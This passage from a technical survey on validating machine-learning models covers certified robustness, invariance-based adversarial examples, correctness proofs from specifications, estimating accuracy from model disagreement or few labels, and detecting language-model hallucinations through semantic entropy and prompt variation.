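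Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that reported improvements in certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, about a third of the standard deviation between seeds on MNIST. This is a reason to ask for repeated training runs, though it does not show that the improvements were luck. Le and Cao trained with an ordinary loss, and seeds may matter less for networks trained specifically to be certifiable.

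Choosing the seed with the most certificates is also unreliable. Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST, but as low as 0.31 at one radius on photographs of the Martian surface, which the networks classified by whether they showed frost. With only 50 images in each half, a weak correlation is more likely.

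### When the right answer changes within the radius

Certified accuracy depends on one label per test case, the label for the original image. If that label is right and applies to every image within the certified radius, a correct prediction with a certificate is correct for all those images. However, the label is only assumed to apply to every image within the radius, and that assumption can be false.

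Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes to an image that make people see a different digit. For example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. For each of 100 MNIST digits, their program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to change each pixel of the original by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the same limit. They showed the results to 40 people and counted a change as successful if at least 70% of an image's viewers agreed on a new label, which happened for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

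They then tested a network whose developers had proved that it was at least 87% accurate on MNIST under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as a robust network should, but agreed with people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof was valid, but it defined a correct answer as one that matched the original digit's label, and many of the altered images no longer showed that digit.

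A classifier can therefore be too sensitive, changing its answer when the right answer stays the same, or too invariant, keeping its answer when the right answer changes. Training against excessive sensitivity made excessive invariance worse. When people gave automatically generated examples, with changes limited to 0.4, a different label from the original, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 51% of the time, while one designed to be robust agreed 8%. Even networks trained to resist changes of less than 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one.

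Stability can conflict with correctness because pixel distance is a poor measure of what a picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier that ignores all changes of that size will miss the pineapple, and one that reacts to all of them will react to noise. A better measure of distance would help, but they proved that finding a perfect one is as hard as classification itself. With a perfect measure, images with the same label would always be closer together than images with different labels, so one could classify any new image by its nearest labelled example.

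Ordinary test sets don't expose excessive invariance, because they contain few borderline images. MNIST's digits are centred and clean, so a network can score well using crude features. The number of bright pixels, for instance, predicts an 8 fairly well, and small changes to an image barely affect it.

How much this matters depends on the radius. Replacing the pineapple requires a radius of 19, but the largest that Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet was 3, so their certificates do not cover that change. But an object that takes up only a few pixels could disappear within a much smaller radius. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was then the only image task for which researchers had achieved strong robustness.

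The two faults may be less opposed than these results suggest. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that training on both kinds of altered image together gave relatively high robustness to both, while training on one kind and then the other worked less well. The study had to use human labels because the earlier program did not determine the new labels correctly. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes it as an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over to large changes that leave the model's answer the same.

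### Proving correctness from a specification

A proof of correctness needs the right answer for every image it covers, not just the labelled ones. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, show that such a proof is possible when someone can specify a state space, which contains every situation of interest, and an observation process, which determines the images each situation can produce. Each situation also determines the right answer for its images.

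Their example is a network that estimates a camera's position from a 32 × 32 pixel picture of an idealised road. Only two things vary: the camera's sideways offset, over a range of about 4 metres, and its viewing angle, from −60° to 60°. Yang and Rinard divided this space into 960,000 small rectangles, or tiles. For each tile, they:

1. read off the range of true offsets and angles;
2. calculated the range of values that each pixel could take;
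3. used a robustness verifier to bound the network's outputs over all those pixel values;
4. took the largest possible gap between an output and a true value.

If the true offset in a tile lies between 10.0 and 10.1 units and the network's output lies between 9.8 and 10.6, the error cannot exceed 0.6. The third step is ordinary robustness verification, while the first provides the range of the true offset, which a robustness certificate does not include.

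The largest error bound over all the tiles was 12.66 units (about 63 cm) for the offset and 7.13° for the angle. For 99% of the state space, the offset bound was below 2.65 units (about 13 cm). When Yang and Rinard sampled camera positions, they found errors of up to 9.12 units and 4.08°, so the bounds were not far above the network's actual largest errors. Whether an error of 63 cm is acceptable depends on the use, as in any validation.

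The method also works for classifiers. A tile counts as correct if all its situations have the same true label and the network will always give that label the highest score. Otherwise the method gives no guarantee. Brau and colleagues' remark that no paradigm comes close to certifying correctness is therefore too strong for such cases, where developers can work through the possible true answers in advance and don't need them when the model is in use.

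This condition is hard to meet. With two variables, the calculation took about 15 hours on 40 processors. If a third variable, such as the camera's height, needed 1,000 steps and each tile took as long as before, the same processors would need about 20 months. Yang and Rinard expect the method to suit problems with few variables and an observation process that can be modeled precisely. Reading a dial under fixed lighting might qualify. A specification for wolves and huskies would have to cover every animal's shape, fur and pose, the light and the background, and a rule for which of these animals are wolves.

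Even a complete proof applies only to the world its specification describes. Such a proof is verification in the original sense, because the specification provides an exact answer against which to measure the network's error, as the drag-free equations did for the skydiver program. If the specification omits shadows, rain or worn paint that real roads have, that is a model-form error, and finding it requires photographs of real roads with measured camera positions.

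Users can get some warning of such cases by checking whether a picture's pixel values fall within the ranges for at least one tile. This check is easy, whereas Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to tell whether a picture could have come from their idealised road. If the values do not fall within the ranges for any tile, the guarantee does not apply to that picture. Otherwise, the network's answer is close to its answer for some picture from the specified world, for which the error bound holds.

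## What can agreement reveal about accuracy when there are no labels?

Yang and Rinard could prove correctness because their specification supplied the right answer for every picture. Most photographs have no such specification, and new ones often have no labels either. A tester can still run two networks on them and count how often the answers differ. This disagreement rate sets a minimum for the networks' error but no maximum. Estimating accuracy from it requires an assumption about the errors that the networks share.

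### What disagreement proves

If two networks give different labels to a photograph that has only one right label, at least one of the networks is wrong. So if they disagree on 10% of the photographs, their error rates add up to at least 10%, and their average error rate is at least 5%. In general, the average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. This holds for any two networks and any set of photographs, provided that each photograph has only one right label. About a third of ImageNet's photographs don't meet that condition.

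To see why there is no matching maximum, let a be the share of photographs on which exactly one network is wrong, b the share on which both are wrong with different labels, and c the share on which both give the same wrong label. The disagreement rate is d = a + b. The two error rates add up to a + 2b + 2c, so

average error = d/2 + b/2 + c

The last term, c, is the share of consistent errors. It adds to the error without affecting the disagreement rate, so it can be large even when d is zero.

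If two networks have the same error rate e, and e is at most 50%, their disagreement rate can be anywhere from 0 to 2e. Suppose each misclassifies 130 of 1,000 photographs of wolves and huskies. They never disagree if they are wrong about the same 130, and they disagree on 26% of the photographs if they have no errors in common.

If the tester already knows one network's error rate, e, then the rate at which the two networks disagree, d, limits the other network's error rate. The second network can be wrong where the first is right only if they disagree, so its error rate is at most e + d and, by the same reasoning, at least e − d. For example, if a classifier has an error rate of 13% on a park's photographs and a retrained version gives different answers on 2% of them, the new version's error rate must be between 11% and 15%. The tester needs no new labels to work this out. If the photographs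 come from another park, the 13% figure may not apply.

### Contradictory probabilities

A classifier's probabilities for a single photograph can also contradict each other, which proves without labels that some are wrong. In *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification*, Patrone and Kearsley (2025) derive conditions that the best possible classifier must meet.

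Suppose a developer trains separate classifiers to tell wolves from huskies, huskies from foxes, and wolves from foxes. Let R₁₂ be the number of times more probable a given photograph is among huskies (class 2) than among wolves (class 1), and define R₂₃ and R₁₃ in the same way, with foxes as class 3. These ratios must satisfy

R₁₂ × R₂₃ = R₁₃

Suppose a wolf–husky classifier rates a photograph as 100 times as probable among wolves as among huskies, and a husky–fox classifier rates it as 100 times as probable among huskies as among foxes. Together, these ratings imply that the photograph is 10,000 times as probable among wolves as among foxes, so a wolf–fox classifier that rates it as equally probable among both contradicts the other two. Patrone and Kearsley use the term "self-consistency" for the condition that the three ratings agree.

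Another condition, normalization, is that each class's probabilities must add up to 1 over all possible photographs. For instance, a classifier cannot rate every photograph as more probable among foxes than among wolves.

Patrone and Kearsley's monotonicity condition applies when developers train a classifier for different mixes of animals. As the assumed share of wolves rises, the answer for a given photograph may change from "husky" to "wolf", but never back. They tested this on handwritten 1s, 2s and 7s, training networks to tell each pair of digits apart under 99 different assumed mixes. The answer for an image occasionally switched more than once.

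Meeting the conditions is much weaker evidence about a classifier's accuracy than violating them. For two classes, Patrone and Kearsley prove under mild assumptions that a classifier that meets them would be optimal for *some* pair of distributions, but these need not be the distributions of real wolves and huskies. If a developer swapped the names "wolf" and "husky" throughout, the ratios would still multiply correctly, but every right answer would become wrong.

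The self-consistency condition also cannot detect errors in an ordinary network that outputs one list of probabilities for all the classes, because ratios taken from a single list always multiply correctly.

### When disagreement matches the test error

In experiments, the rate at which two classifiers disagree is often much closer to their error rate than the possible range of zero to twice that rate suggests. Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that two networks trained on separate datasets of the same size disagree about as often as each is wrong. When there are only two classes, this means that the networks share about half of their errors, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

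In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the match nearly holds even for networks trained on the same data. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and varied settings such as network width and depth. For each setting, they trained two copies that differed in their starting weights, the order of the training images, or the images themselves.

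When the copies had different training images, the test error was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement rate. When they had the same images, it was 1 to 1.3 times that rate, so a disagreement rate of 30% corresponded to an error of 30% to 39%. Networks trained on the same data share more of their errors, so their disagreement rate tends to underestimate their error.

The table gives averages for networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The last column is a measure of calibration error that limits how large the gap can be.

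| Difference between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement rate | Gap (points) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 1.2 | 0.044 |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 1.3 | 0.049 |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 3.0 | 0.098 |
| Order of images only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 3.3 | 0.101 |

Disagreement also rose and fell with test error across settings, with a squared correlation generally above 0.85. The squared correlation fell to around 0.7 when Jiang and colleagues looked only at networks trained with augmented images, or only at those trained without them, so disagreement is a weaker guide to choosing between similar networks.

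They also tested distribution shift with PACS, a dataset of seven kinds of object shown in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained pairs of networks on one style and tested them on all four. For networks first trained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. These exceptions can't be identified from the unlabelled test images alone.

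Nakkiran and Bansal found many images with more disagreement than error and many with more error than disagreement. The two kinds roughly cancel out over the whole test set, which produces the match. This contradicts the explanation that every image is either so easy that all networks get it right or so hard that they all guess at random. If that were true, error and disagreement would be equal for each image, because with ten labels a random guess is wrong 90% of the time and two random guesses differ 90% of the time.

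### Why calibration produces the match

Jiang and colleagues show that the expected disagreement between two training runs equals their expected error if the ensemble of all the networks that the training procedure could produce is calibrated. Suppose that 70% of runs label a photograph "wolf" and 30% label it "husky". Two runs chosen at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. A random run is wrong 30% of the time if the animal is a wolf and 70% of the time if it is a husky, so disagreement does not equal error on this one photograph. But in a calibrated ensemble, 70% of the photographs with this split of votes show wolves and 30% show huskies, so the average error on them is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, the same as the disagreement rate.

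The proof for any number of labels takes a few lines. For each photograph and label, let q be the share of runs that give the photograph that label. The ensemble has what Jiang and colleagues call class-aggregated calibration if, for every value of q, the label is correct in a share q of the photograph–label pairs with that value.

Let n be the number of photographs and m_q the number of pairs in the group for q. Two independent runs both choose a given label with probability q², so

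expected agreement = Σ m_q × q² / n

A single run chooses the label with probability q, and this counts as a right answer only if the label is true. Calibration puts the number of true pairs in the group at q × m_q, so

expected accuracy = Σ q × (q × m_q) / n

The two sums are identical, so expected agreement equals expected accuracy. Equivalently, expected disagreement equals expected error, which Jiang and colleagues call the Generalization Disagreement Equality.

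If calibration is imperfect, let t_q be the share of pairs in the group whose label is actually true. The gap between disagreement and error is then |Σ m_q × q × (t_q − q)| / n. Because q is never more than 1, the gap is at most

Σ m_q × |t_q − q| / n

This limit is the class-aggregated calibration error in the table's last column. It is loose there, at three to four times the actual gap, partly because it adds up the absolute values of the deviations, even though some of the deviations cancel.

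Perfect calibration is a demanding condition because it rules out errors that every run shares. When every run gives a photograph the same label, q is 1, and calibration requires that label to be right. If every run calls huskies on snow "wolf", the condition fails, and those photographs add to the error but not to the disagreement. Total disagreement may still equal total error if the runs disagree more than they should about other photographs, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

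The theorem also concerns the average over all possible pairs of runs, whereas a tester usually has one pair. An ensemble of two is badly calibrated because q can only be 0, ½ or 1, and its calibration error in the CIFAR-10 experiment was above 0.4. Yet the disagreement rates of single pairs had a standard deviation of only about 2 points. Jiang and colleagues leave open why single pairs come so close to the average. Disagreement estimates the typical error of one network, not the error of the ensemble's majority vote, which is usually lower.

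### Predicted error and actual error

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the disagreement rate is the model's own prediction of its error. If the true labels were replaced with labels drawn at random from the ensemble's votes, the error of a random run would equal the disagreement rate. The true labels come from elsewhere, and the argument connects them to the disagreement rate only by assuming calibration.

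In their example there are two labels, A and B. For some kind of input, A is the true label 70% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of only 20%. If the model draws its answers with these probabilities:

- it expects to be right with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, so its predicted error is 0.32
- it is actually right with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, so its actual error is 0.62

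A tester who estimated error from disagreement would report a 32% error for a model that is wrong almost twice as often. The half-disagreement bound still holds, but it implies only that the error is at least 16%.

The example also shows that the tester does not need to train a second network. The same calculation works for any single network that outputs probabilities, as Jiang and colleagues had remarked. The estimate then depends on that network's confidence, so an overconfident network will seem more accurate than it is.

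Kirsch and Gal mainly object that the method is circular. The theorem limits the gap between disagreement and error only if the ensemble is well calibrated on the new data. Checking this requires labels for the new data, and a tester who has those labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reviewing a draft of the criticism. They suggest that testers may be able to assume calibration when the new cases resemble the training data.

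Kirsch and Gal tested whether calibration can be assumed. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and ran them on the CIFAR-10 test images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten kinds of object. They measured calibration first on the images the networks disagreed about least, then gradually added the others. Calibration got worse as images were added, on both test sets and by all three measures, and it was markedly worse on CINIC-10. The theorem's limit is therefore loosest for the images where a tester needs it most.

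The actual gap between disagreement and error, however, levelled off as the number of images grew, and test error rose almost linearly with disagreement. This supports the experimental finding of Jiang and colleagues, but not their explanation of it. A tester who has seen disagreement match error on several labelled sets of similar photographs has some reason to expect the same on the next set. That reason depends on the earlier comparisons with labels, and it weakens as the photographs become less similar.

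Some developers look for disagreement inside a single network. The tool SelfChecker finds which label each layer's activity most resembles and raises an alarm if most of the selected layers point to a different label from the final answer. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier tests in which SelfChecker flagged about 61% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, so it missed roughly four in ten errors. When Pinconschi and colleagues tried to reproduce the published results for SelfChecker and a similar tool, they had difficulty even with the original data and models, and more with others. The two tools' code also computed the same measures in different ways.

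### Why no method works for every shift

Methods that don't use disagreement face the same circularity. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider a tester who knows everything about the old cases, and everything about the new cases except their labels. They prove that the tester can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new cases if and only if the available information and assumptions also determine the true probability of each label for each new case. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

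Suppose two different rules for labelling the new photographs both fit everything the tester knows, and a classifier follows one of them. The classifier is 100% accurate if that rule is the true one and less accurate if the other is. The tester sees the same data in both cases, so no calculation can determine which rule is true.

The tester therefore has to assume something about how the cases have changed. Under covariate shift, the mix of photographs changes, but a photograph with a given appearance is as likely to show a wolf as before. The tester can reweight the old labelled photographs to match the new mix if the old set contains every kind of photograph in the new one. Under label shift, the mix of animals changes, but wolves and huskies each look the way they did before. The tester can estimate the new share of wolves from the unlabelled photographs and reweight the two classes to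 match.

Garg and colleagues show that the same data can imply one error rate under covariate shift and another under label shift. In an invented example, an old test set has 400 wolves, all on snow, and 400 huskies, 100 on snow and 300 on grass. The classifier labels every animal on snow "wolf" and every animal on grass "husky", so it is 87.5% accurate. In a new, unlabelled set, 85% of the photographs show snow.

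| What changed | Share of wolves | Share of huskies on snow | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of backgrounds (covariate shift) | 68% | 53% | 83% |
| Mix of animals (label shift) | 80% | 25% | 95% |
| More huskies on snow, same mix of animals | 50% | 70% | 65% |

In all three cases, 85% of the photographs show snow, the classifier gives the same answers, and networks that had all learned to recognise snow would agree on every photograph. To tell the cases apart, the tester needs to know something about the animals or the weather, or to label some of the photographs.

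Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method called Average Thresholded Confidence. The tester first sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old labelled photographs below it equals the classifier's error rate on those photographs. If the classifier got 130 of 1,000 wrong, the threshold is set so that 130 of its answers fall below it. The estimated error rate on new photographs is the share that falls below the same threshold, so 210 out of 1,000 would mean an estimated accuracy of 79%.

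On image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Kirsch and Gal note that it did better than disagreement but also got worse as the shift grew. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it must fail for some shifts. For example, it would fail on huskies on snow if the classifier was so confident they were wolves that its confidence stayed above the threshold.

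### Adding a few labels

A small random sample of labels from the new cases removes the need to guess what has changed. The question is then how much the unlabelled cases add. One way to combine the two is prediction-powered inference, which takes a cheap substitute for accuracy, measures it on all the cases, and uses the labelled ones to correct it. With consistency as the substitute, the formula is:

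estimated accuracy = consistency on all cases + (accuracy − consistency) on the labelled cases

In the invented example of 1,000 images, the classifier's first version was 92% consistent and 87% accurate. In a random labelled sample, the second term (accuracy minus consistency) averages −5 points, so the estimate averages 92 − 5 = 87%. The estimate is right on average even when consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy.

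A poor substitute can still make the estimate less precise. For that classifier, 100 labels alone give a standard error of 3.4 points. Adding consistency in this way raises it to 3.8, even with unlimited unlabelled images. Multiplying consistency by about a quarter in both terms lowers the standard error to 3.3, which is what 105 labels alone would give. The consistency check therefore adds as much precision as about five extra labels per hundred, or about one after the retraining that made the classifier 99% consistent.

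Better substitutes for true labels reduce the number of labels an evaluation needs. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka et al., 2025) presents SSME, a method that uses the probabilities from several classifiers at once. SSME first guesses the label of each unlabelled case from the classifiers' average score. It then estimates how the scores are distributed within each class, uses these distributions to revise the guesses, and repeats the two steps. Labelled cases keep their true labels throughout. Finally, it draws labels for the unlabelled cases from the fitted probabilities and evaluates each classifier against them.

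On five tasks, including predicting hospital admissions and detecting toxic comments, SSME estimated accuracy to within 1.5 percentage points on average, using 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases. The closest competing method was within 3.4 points. Estimates from the 20 labels alone had an error 5.6 times as large as SSME's. This ratio fell to 3.0 with 50 labels and 1.6 with 100.

These results depend on the unlabelled cases coming from the same distribution as the labelled ones, which Shanmugam and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue in practice. The classifiers may also share errors. If they all confidently call huskies on snow "wolf", their scores for those photographs look like their scores for wolves, and only labels can reveal the mistake. If such photographs make up 5% of the cases, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none.

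*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulates a language model that judges each item several times. The paper then estimates the share of positive items from the pattern of repeated judgments, without using any labels. When positive and negative items drew only slightly different judgments, the estimate was 21 percentage points too high.

In the hardest setting, the simulated model accepted negative items more often than positive ones. Its repeated judgments could still separate the items into two groups, but they could not show which group was positive. The estimated share of positive items was 30 points too high, and the ranking of items had an AUROC of 0.27, worse than chance. With labels for 10% of the items, the estimated share was about right on average and the AUROC rose to 0.72. When the model accepted positive items more often than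 negative ones, labels corrected the estimated share but did not improve the ranking.

Labels can be useful even when they say very little. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates accuracy from labels that only rule out one answer. A fox specialist who cannot tell a wolf from a husky may still know that a photograph does not show a fox. Suppose there are K possible labels and each wrong one is equally likely to be the one ruled out. A right answer never matches the ruled-out label, and a wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1). If q is the share of answers that avoid the ruled-out label, then 1 − q = (1 − accuracy)/(K − 1), which gives

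accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With ten possible labels and q = 98.5%, the estimated accuracy is 86.5%. But for a classifier with 87% accuracy and ten possible labels, the tester needs about ten times as many of these labels as ordinary ones to get the same margin of error.

Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, proves that unlabelled cases cannot entirely replace labels. The proof allows for a developer who may have trained on the labelled test cases and a tester who can run the model on any number of unlabelled inputs. If more than one candidate for the true rule fits the labelled cases, some error in the estimated accuracy remains however many unlabelled inputs the tester uses.

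For example, suppose each input is a string of d zeros and ones. The correct label depends on whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, but the tester does not know which positions count. Working them out takes about d labelled strings. Even with those labels, a simple check can fail, because a model might memorise the right answers for the labelled strings and use the wrong positions for all the others. It would score 100% on the labelled strings and follow an odd-or-even rule on almost all strings, but be wrong on about half of them.

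The tester can expose this model with a self-corrector, a technique from program testing. To check a string x, the tester picks a random string r and flips the digits of x wherever r has a one to get a third string. Under any rule of this kind, the answer for x is "odd" exactly when the answers for r and the third string differ, so the tester can work out the answer for x from the model's answers to those two strings. The tester repeats this with many random choices of r and takes the majority result. The random strings are almost never among those the model memorised, so the majority result follows the model's wrong rule. With enough labelled strings to compare, the results contradict about half of the known labels.

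Here the model's answers to different inputs help reveal its accuracy, because a known mathematical rule connects the right answers and the tester compares the result with true labels. No such rule connects the right labels of three photographs of wolves and huskies.

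## What happens when a language model repeats the same wrong answer?

A tester can look for disagreement among a language model's answers without training a second model, because most language models choose their words partly at random. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program that runs it draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most probable token, and higher temperatures make the others more likely. Asking the same question ten times at a temperature above zero is therefore a perturbation test in which only the random draws change.

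### Semantic entropy

Matching answers are harder to count in text than in labels, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by calculating entropy over meanings instead of wordings. For each question, they:

1. sampled ten answers from the model;
2. grouped the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implied the other in the context of the question (another language model, GPT-3.5, judged this);
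3. added up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculated the entropy of the totals.

The entropy formula is the one given earlier for label probabilities, with groups in place of labels and each group's total probability rescaled so that the totals add up to 1. A simpler version uses each group's share of the ten answers instead of its total probability and works about as well.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" gives the example of a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. The right answer is KRAS G12C, but the model sometimes answered KRAS G12D. If seven of ten answers were G12C and three were G12D, the semantic entropy would be 0.88 bits. It would be zero if all ten answers were the same, whether G12C or G12D.

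Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. The step that groups answers by meaning sometimes failed. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in two others, the method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

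Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. They state that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong, for example after learning a common misconception from its training data. Their test counted systematic errors too, so the 0.79 is an average over errors the method can detect and errors it cannot.

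### Self-consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated self-consistent errors from inconsistent ones. They took a model's answer to a question at temperature zero, then sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

A model that gives the same answer 15 times could still give a different one the next time. If it had a 10% chance of answering differently each time, all 15 answers would match about 21% of the time. Fifteen matches rule out only a chance above about 18% of answering differently, at 95% confidence.

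Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the larger models' errors.

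They then measured how well several detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.763 | 0.625 |
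| Probe trained on labelled answers | 0.925 | 0.792 |

The definition of a self-consistent error almost guarantees the dramatic result in the first row. Tan and colleagues selected errors for which all the samples agreed, so the semantic entropy of these errors is at or near zero, and no right answer can score lower than zero. If every such error scored exactly zero, the AUROC would be half the share of right answers that also scored zero, and a value of 0.461 would put that share at 92%. The other rows are more informative because those detectors do not measure agreement between samples, yet they also did worse on self-consistent errors. One of them is the probe, a small network that learns to recognise wrong answers from the language model's internal activity.

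A detector's overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs for the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is. Using the table's figures for semantic entropy, the overall AUROC would be 0.80 if 20% of a model's errors were self-consistent and 0.55 if 80% were. A detector that worked well on a small model could therefore fail on a larger one from the same family whose errors were more often self-consistent, even if it detected each kind of error as well as before.

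### Changing the prompt

Repeated sampling leaves the prompt unchanged, so it cannot show whether an answer depends on how the tester asked the question. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions, varying each prompt in many ways that should not change the right answer. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, they arranged the six worked examples at the start of the prompt in 50 orders. For Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they arranged the answer options in 20 orders.

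Prompt multiplicity occurs when prompts with similar accuracy produce different answers to individual questions. Ambiguity measures it as the share of questions for which at least two versions of the prompt produce different answers.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Standard deviation between prompts | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Chat, Med-HALT | 34.84% | 0.42 points | 60.54% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, Med-HALT | 34.55% | 0.23 points | 31.03% |
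| Llama3-8B-Instruct, TruthfulQA | 39.34% | 0.75 points | 17.14% |

Llama2-13B-Chat's accuracy on Med-HALT hardly changed from one prompt to another, but its answers to most of the questions changed. Accuracy can stay level because changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong, and a change from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect it. A tester who measured only accuracy would think the models in the first two rows were interchangeable.

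Across all 16 models, ambiguity was 14% to 23% on TruthfulQA and 31% to 70% on Med-HALT. The number of prompts does not explain the difference, because adding prompts never lowers ambiguity and TruthfulQA had more of them. The way the prompts were varied might explain part of it, since reordering the answer options may affect a model's answers more than reordering the examples before the question.

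Ganesh and colleagues also sorted individual questions by whether the model's answer was stable, meaning that two randomly chosen prompts had at least an 80% chance of producing the same answer. A model that alternates between two answers must give one of them about 89% of the time to meet this threshold. Most errors on TruthfulQA were stable. For example, Llama3-8B-Instruct named Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. Many more of the Med-HALT errors were unstable, often on questions with numerical answers. The same model varied between 1, 1.5 and 2 hours when asked how long the cervix must stop dilating before doctors call labour arrested.

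Bloom-7.1B, another of the models, came close to being the constant classifier described earlier when tested on FEVER, a set of claims to label as true or false. Its accuracy was 50.03%, no better than guessing, and its ambiguity was 0.61% over 50 prompts, so it probably gave nearly every claim the same label. On another true-or-false test, its ambiguity was 100%, but its accuracy was still no better than guessing, at 50.22%.

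A model can become less consistent as it becomes more accurate. When asked about a bar owner who retired in 1989, Llama3-8B-Instruct usually chose an answer that gave the year as 1992. Ganesh and colleagues then added a search step that gave the model a Wikipedia passage. Some paraphrases of the question retrieved a passage with the right year, and the model corrected its answer. Others did not retrieve one, so the chance that two paraphrases produced the same answer fell from 82% to 45%.

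### Do detectors track consistency or correctness?

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that common error detectors detect consistency rather than correctness. They tested four detectors that need only one answer. Two use the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, and one compares the model's internal representations of the question and the answer. The fourth, which they call SelfCheck, prompts the model with "Is the above statement correct?" and records the probability of "Yes".

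One kind of test compared a detector's average score for right answers with its average for wrong answers in each of the 16 models, to see whether the two differed systematically across the models. A second kind compared stable and unstable answers in the same way. There were 12 tests of each kind, one for each combination of the four detectors and three question sets. The difference between stable and unstable answers was statistically significant (p < 0.05) in 11 of the 12 tests, and the difference between right and wrong answers in six.

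This supports a weaker conclusion than the one Ganesh and colleagues draw, because p-values do not measure the size of a difference. If a detector's average score were higher for stable answers in all 16 models, the p-value would be about 0.00003, however small the gap. AUROCs for both comparisons would have shown how well each detector separates the answers. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may have more predictive power than their test shows. Six significant results out of 12 would also be very unlikely if detectors did not respond to correctness at all.

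SelfCheck showed the opposite pattern on Wiki-FACTOR, a set of questions built from Wikipedia. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones (p = 0.001) more clearly than stable answers from unstable ones (p = 0.058). This reversal disappeared when Ganesh and colleagues lowered the threshold for stability from 80% to 70%, but the p-value for correctness also rose, to 0.176. Whether an answer is right does not depend on that threshold, so something else must have differed between the two analyses. Overall, the four detectors responded more reliably to stability than to correctness, and none clearly separated right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, where most errors are stable.

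### Do newer models still repeat their errors?

Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Experiments published in 2026 found consistent errors in newer models too, but their results differ on how much these errors weaken agreement as a sign of correctness.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces many of these errors to post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The researchers asked five models with 7 to 14 billion weights 22,267 factual questions, before and after post-training, and counted wrong answers in which the model's average confidence per token was at least 95%. Post-training increased the number of these confident errors 10 to 35 times. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 50 to 1,768. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each of these questions, the post-trained models repeated 68.4%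 of the confident errors identically.

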